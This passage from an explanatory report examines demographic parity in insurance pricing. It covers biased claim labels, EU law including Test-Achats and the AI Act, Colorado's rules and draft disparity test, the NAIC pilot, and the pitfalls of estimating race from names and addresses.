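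*Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing* (2025) gives a more mixed theoretical result. When a seller sets its most profitable non-discriminatory prices, customers generally keep some of the benefit of buying, but some people who would be worth serving go without. A premium increase could similarly lead some of A's drivers to give up optional cover, even if no rival could offer them a lower price. Hansen and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Huang and Shimao that addresses insurance more directly, examining how pricing constraints affect demand, insurers and consumer welfare.

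### If the recorded costs are wrong

As with yes/no decisions, some of the measured loss may come from removing errors in the records. In the 400/500 example, moving both groups to 450 euros raises the average squared error against the records from 0 to 2,500 whatever caused the gap, but the error against fair cost depends on the cause.

| Cause of the gap | B's fair cost | Squared error against fair cost, before parity | After parity |
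|---|---|---|---|
| B wrongly blamed | 400 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| The 500 is real | 500 | 0 | 2,500 |
| B's claims underpaid | 600 | 5,000 | 12,500 |

The same measured loss can therefore occur whether the true error halves or increases greatly. The Belgian forest's 16% loss is ambiguous in the same way. The motor and health datasets record one outcome per policy, with no independent assessment of what it should have been. The simulated claims have no label bias by design, so the accuracy loss there is real.

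Boonen and colleagues infer that the original gap between men's and women's average premiums came mainly from discrimination and not from real differences in risk, because their most equal model produced similar averages for both. That model replaces each characteristic with the part that sex does not linearly predict. But this gives the adjusted characteristics the same average for men and women, so it would push the premiums together even if every difference in risk were real.

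Evidence of bias against women would not necessarily support parity either. The older US studies of injury claims found that adjusters assigned too much blame to women. If that happened in these motor portfolios, women's fair costs would be lower than their recorded costs, and raising their premiums towards men's would increase the error.

In the glass-breakage data, women's claims cost about 10 euros less than those of comparable men. If the insurer underpaid women for the same damage, their fair cost is higher than the records suggest, and parity moves their premiums in the right direction by raising them. If women's glass was cheaper to replace, parity overcharges them. Comparing the repair invoices with the payments would help show which explanation is right.

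## Whether insurers may and can impose parity

Several methods for achieving demographic parity adjust a premium according to the policyholder's group. Using them may be illegal, since a ban on direct discrimination forbids charging two people differently because of their group. Many insurers also don't record race, which makes racial parity harder to impose in practice.

### Using the group in training or in every quote

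In the earlier example with equal groups, the barycentre adds 50 euros to every premium in group A and subtracts 50 from every premium in group B. If the original model ignored group, two drivers with the same car, postcode and record would have the same original premium, say 450 euros. After the correction, the driver in A pays 500 euros and the driver in B pays 400. The averages are now equal, but only because the insurer charges otherwise identical drivers different premiums based on their group.

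The conflict disappears if the original gap came entirely from using group in the model. Two otherwise identical drivers who start at 410 and 510 euros both end at 460. An insurer could then reach the same price without knowing anyone's group when it quotes, by averaging the group-specific costs, as in the discrimination-free price.

| Method | Needs the group to build the model | Needs the group for each quote or decision |
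|---|---|---|
| Barycentre, full or partial | Yes | Yes |
| Group-specific cut-offs | Yes | Yes |
| Inputs adjusted by group | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial training | Yes | No |
| DPTree and DPForest | Yes | No |
| Massaging and reweighing | Yes | No |

The methods in the lower half are easier to defend in court, but they don't guarantee parity as directly. One version of the cut-off method estimates a person's group from other characteristics, so the insurer doesn't have to ask for it. But the method still infers a protected attribute in order to act on it, which opponents of proxy discrimination want to prevent.

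### Test-Achats and premiums for men and women

EU Directive 2004/113 requires equal treatment of men and women in the supply of goods and services. For insurance contracts signed after 21 December 2007, it forbids using sex in a way that gives individuals different premiums or benefits. An exemption let member states keep proportionate differences where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. After a challenge by Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organisation, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the exemption in March 2011, with effect from 21 December 2012. The Court held that the exemption worked against the directive's aim of equal treatment because it had no time limit.

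In *Test-Achats*, the Court struck down the exemption without finding that insurers' statistics were wrong. The exemption already required accurate data. The ruling therefore offers little support for the argument that biased labels justify parity, and more for the argument that men and women should share costs whatever the records show.

The ban applies to individual premiums, not group averages. Under guidelines the European Commission published in December 2011, for example, insurers may charge more for powerful engines even though men drive them more often, as long as engine size is a risk factor in its own right. Men can therefore still pay more than women on average. A rating factor that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage may count as indirect discrimination unless the insurer can justify it by a legitimate aim pursued through appropriate and necessary means.

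The Commission's guidelines also let insurers collect data on sex and use it internally, for example to calculate reserves and monitor the mix of customers. An EU insurer can therefore measure the gap between men's and women's premiums. Using this data to train a DPTree is probably lawful too, since the finished tree assigns the same price to a man and a woman who give the same answers. But an EU insurer could not sell policies at prices corrected with the barycentre, because the corrections depend on whether the driver is a man or a woman.

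*Test-Achats* does not restrict pricing by age. A separate directive from 2000 bans discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in the supply of services and has no actuarial exemption.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk. This category excludes motor and home insurance, and models used to detect fraudulent claims. High-risk systems must follow rules on risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight, none of which requires parity.

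Those duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to insurance, and the later one to AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data, including ethnic origin, religion and health. The AI Act makes an exception where a developer strictly needs such data to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. The developer must limit access to the data and delete them after correcting the bias. Sex and age are not in this category, so an insurer can test its prices for gaps by either one without needing the exception.

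The exception would help an insurer audit a health model for ethnic disparities, and perhaps train a fairer one. It is poorly suited to the barycentre, which would need each customer's ethnic origin for as long as the insurer sold policies. It also does not help an insurer that never recorded ethnic origin.

### Colorado's law and its missing test

Colorado has some of the most detailed American rules on discrimination by insurance models. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) covers external consumer data, such as credit scores and purchasing habits, and models that use such data. It defines unfair discrimination to include using data or models that correlate with a protected attribute and produce a disproportionately negative outcome for a group, if that outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and underwriting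 costs.

A gap in average premiums that matches the gap in losses is therefore likely to be lawful. If drivers cost an average of 400 euros in group A and 500 in group B, average premiums of 400 and 500 would probably pass, while an average of 540 in B would need another justification for the extra 40. This standard is much closer to Baumann and Loi's cost-based test than to parity. Full parity might even conflict with an older rule in many American states that price differences should fairly reflect differences in expected losses and expenses.

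The statute leaves the details to the state's insurance regulator, the Colorado Division of Insurance. Its *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) has applied to life, private car and health insurers since 15 October 2025. Boards must oversee the use of external data and models, and companies must keep an inventory of them and file annual reports. The statute also protects characteristics such as sex, religion and disability, but the regulation requires insurers to look for and remedy unfair discrimination "with respect to race".

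Insurers must also describe their quantitative tests for discrimination, but the Division has never adopted a rule that defines those tests. In its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), the Division excused life insurers from describing any tests in their 2024 and 2025 reports and told them to expect the requirement afterwards. *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, a summary by the compliance company ResourcePro, describes a further version from 10 June 2026 that extends the waiver to car and health insurers and keeps it in place until the Division adopts testing rules. For now, Colorado enforces a ban on unfair discrimination and governance duties, without a numerical threshold.

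### The 2023 draft threshold

The Division did once propose a threshold. According to the law firm Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025), the regulator released a draft for comment in September 2023, and the American Council of Life Insurers answered with its own version in June 2024. The regulator's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* would have required life insurers to take these steps:

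1. Estimate each applicant's race or ethnicity from their name and address.
2. Compare approval rates and premiums per $1,000 of cover for Hispanic, Black and Asian Pacific Islander people with those for White people. The insurer may adjust for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use.
3. Stop if the difference is not statistically significant (a p-value of 0.05 or more).
4. Otherwise, stop if the gap in approvals is under 5 percentage points, or if the group's premium rate is less than 5% above the average for all policies.
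5. If the gap is larger, model the approvals or premiums with and without race, and remedy any external variable whose coefficient changes.

The first four steps test for conditional parity with some tolerance. They compare people of the same age and smoking status but don't check whether deaths justify the difference, although the statute's definition refers to losses. The fifth step is the omitted-variable comparison described earlier, for which the draft sets no tolerance. Adding a variable to a regression nearly always changes the other coefficients a little, so almost any external variable would fail this step if it were applied literally.

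The American Academy of Actuaries objected to the use of p-values because they depend on sample size. Suppose a small insurer approves 88 of 100 White applicants and 78 of 100 Black applicants. The p-value is about 0.06, so the draft requires no further testing despite the ten-point gap. An insurer with 100,000 applicants in each group would fail step 3 with a gap of only half a point. Step 4 would then clear the large insurer, but the draft has no step that would help the small insurer's applicants.

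The premium threshold also has an odd benchmark, the average across all policyholders, which makes the same disparity easier to pass when the group paying more holds a larger share of the policies. For example, if White policyholders pay $1.00 per $1,000 of cover and Black policyholders pay $1.08, Black policyholders pay 6.3% above the average when they hold 20% of the policies, and the insurer must continue testing. When they hold half, they pay 3.8% above the average, and the test ends.

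### The NAIC pilot and Connecticut's proposal

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organisation of US state insurance regulators, spent much of 2026 piloting a common set of questions about AI. NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), the papers for a June meeting, lists twelve participating states, including California, Florida, Colorado and Connecticut. Most states selected between one and ten insurers. The first questions cover how a company uses AI across its business, and regulators can follow up with more detailed ones.

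The regulators later renamed the "AI Systems Evaluation Tool" the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement because the original title had caused confusion about its purpose. It is not a certification, a rating system or a new law, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026). The NAIC planned to consider a revised version for adoption at its autumn meeting. The pilot lets regulators gather evidence but sets no limit on disparities. At least two of the states, Pennsylvania and Iowa, plan to keep companies' answers confidential, so outsiders may learn little from the examinations.

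The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024) reminded companies that decisions made with AI must comply with unfair discrimination laws. In *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, Rodriguez (4 December 2026) reported a proposal to require continuing tests and mechanisms to halt unauthorised actions by AI. This would go further than requiring written governance policies, but a duty to keep testing a system would not in itself oblige insurers to equalise its results.

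Federal law could still override some of these state rules. According to the NAIC's minutes, the White House issued a nonbinding framework in March 2026 asking Congress to pre-empt state AI laws that impose undue burdens.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

Colorado's statute does not require insurers to ask customers about their race, which is why the draft test relied on estimates. The method it chose, Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), starts with the racial mix of people who share a surname and updates it with the first name and the address:

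P(race | surname, first name, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(place | race).

Suppose there are only two groups, and 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are White, so the odds that the applicant is Black are 2 to 3. The applicant's first name is twice as common among Black people, which raises the odds to 4 to 3. A Black person is also three times as likely as a White person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood, which raises the odds to 12 to 3, or an 80% chance. Multiplying the odds this way is valid only if names and addresses are unrelated within each racial group. The draft also has just four categories, with none for Native Americans or people of mixed race.

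Random errors make disparities look smaller, as with the deliberately noisy records discussed earlier. Suppose an insurer approves 92% of White applicants and 84% of Black applicants, and the estimate of race is right for 80% of each group. If the groups are equal in size, the measured gap is 4.8 points instead of 8, just under the draft's threshold. If only a fifth of applicants are Black, half of the applicants classified as Black are really White, and the measured gap falls to 3.5 points.

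Errors in these estimates are often not random, because an address can affect both the estimate and the price. In the two-postcode example, postcode 1 contains 80% of B's drivers and 20% of A's. An insurer that estimates group from postcode alone can count everyone in postcode 1 as B, or count each driver there as 80% B and 20% A.

| What premiums depend on | True gap between groups | Gap if all of postcode 1 counts as B | Gap with 80/20 weights |
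|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode only | 100 | 167 | 100 |
| Group only | 100 | 60 | 36 |

Weighting by probability gives the right answer when prices depend only on postcode. It is least accurate when the insurer charges people directly by group, the most blatant form of discrimination. An auditor who sees a gap of 36 euros cannot tell from the estimates alone how much larger the true gap is.

Sometimes the auditor can't even tell which group pays more. Suppose half of the drivers in postcode 1 pay 400 euros and half pay 600, and the auditor knows that 80% of the postcode's drivers belong to B but not which ones. If all of A's drivers there pay 400, B's average is 525, which is 125 more than A's. If all of A's drivers pay 600, B's average is 475, which is 125 less.

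Self-reported race from a modest number of applicants would settle much of this. With a random sample of 1,000 Black and 1,000 White applicants, an insurer could measure the eight-point approval gap to within about 2.8 points, with 95% confidence. It could also check how often the race estimates are wrong and whether the errors are related to price. A voluntary question on the application form would provide weaker evidence than a properly drawn sample, because people who choose to answer may differ from those who don't.

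Imposing parity is harder than measuring it. An insurer that equalised average premiums between the two postcodes would achieve parity between its estimated groups, even if B's drivers still paid more than A's within each postcode. Methods that use group membership only in training can avoid this problem. An insurer could train a DPTree on the customers who reported their group and then use it to quote to everyone, but this works only if those customers resemble the rest.

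### Whether the rules reach the labels

Most of these rules concern a model's outputs. *Test-Achats* compares the premiums of individual men and women, and Colorado's draft compares approvals and premiums. An insurer whose claims handlers had underpaid one group for years could pass both tests without anyone examining its claims files.

Colorado's statute refers to losses only as the standard for judging a disparity. If false blame has raised B's recorded cost from 400 euros to 500, the inflated figure helps to justify the higher premium. The regulation requires external data to be "credible, relevant, and appropriate", which could catch a bad credit score, but this requirement doesn't cover an insurer's own payment records because they are not external data. Many claim labels come from long-established practices for settling claims, which the statute exempts from testing unless the insurer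 includes them in the testing of a model that uses external data.

The NAIC's questions come somewhat closer to addressing biased labels. PYMNTS reports that they cover training data and validation, so an examiner could ask who decided that past claims were fraudulent and which claims nobody investigated. Whether an examiner asks will depend on the examiner and the state.

The AI Act goes furthest, with data-quality rules that cover how developers collect and label training data. Developers must examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination and make the data as free of errors as possible for their purpose. A health insurer that uses spending as a measure of medical need would have to consider whether the label suits that use. It is less clear whether an underpaid claim counts as an error, since the ledger correctly shows what the insurer paid. The Act's insurance category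 does not cover fraud flags or motor claims, where false accusations and false blame would matter most.
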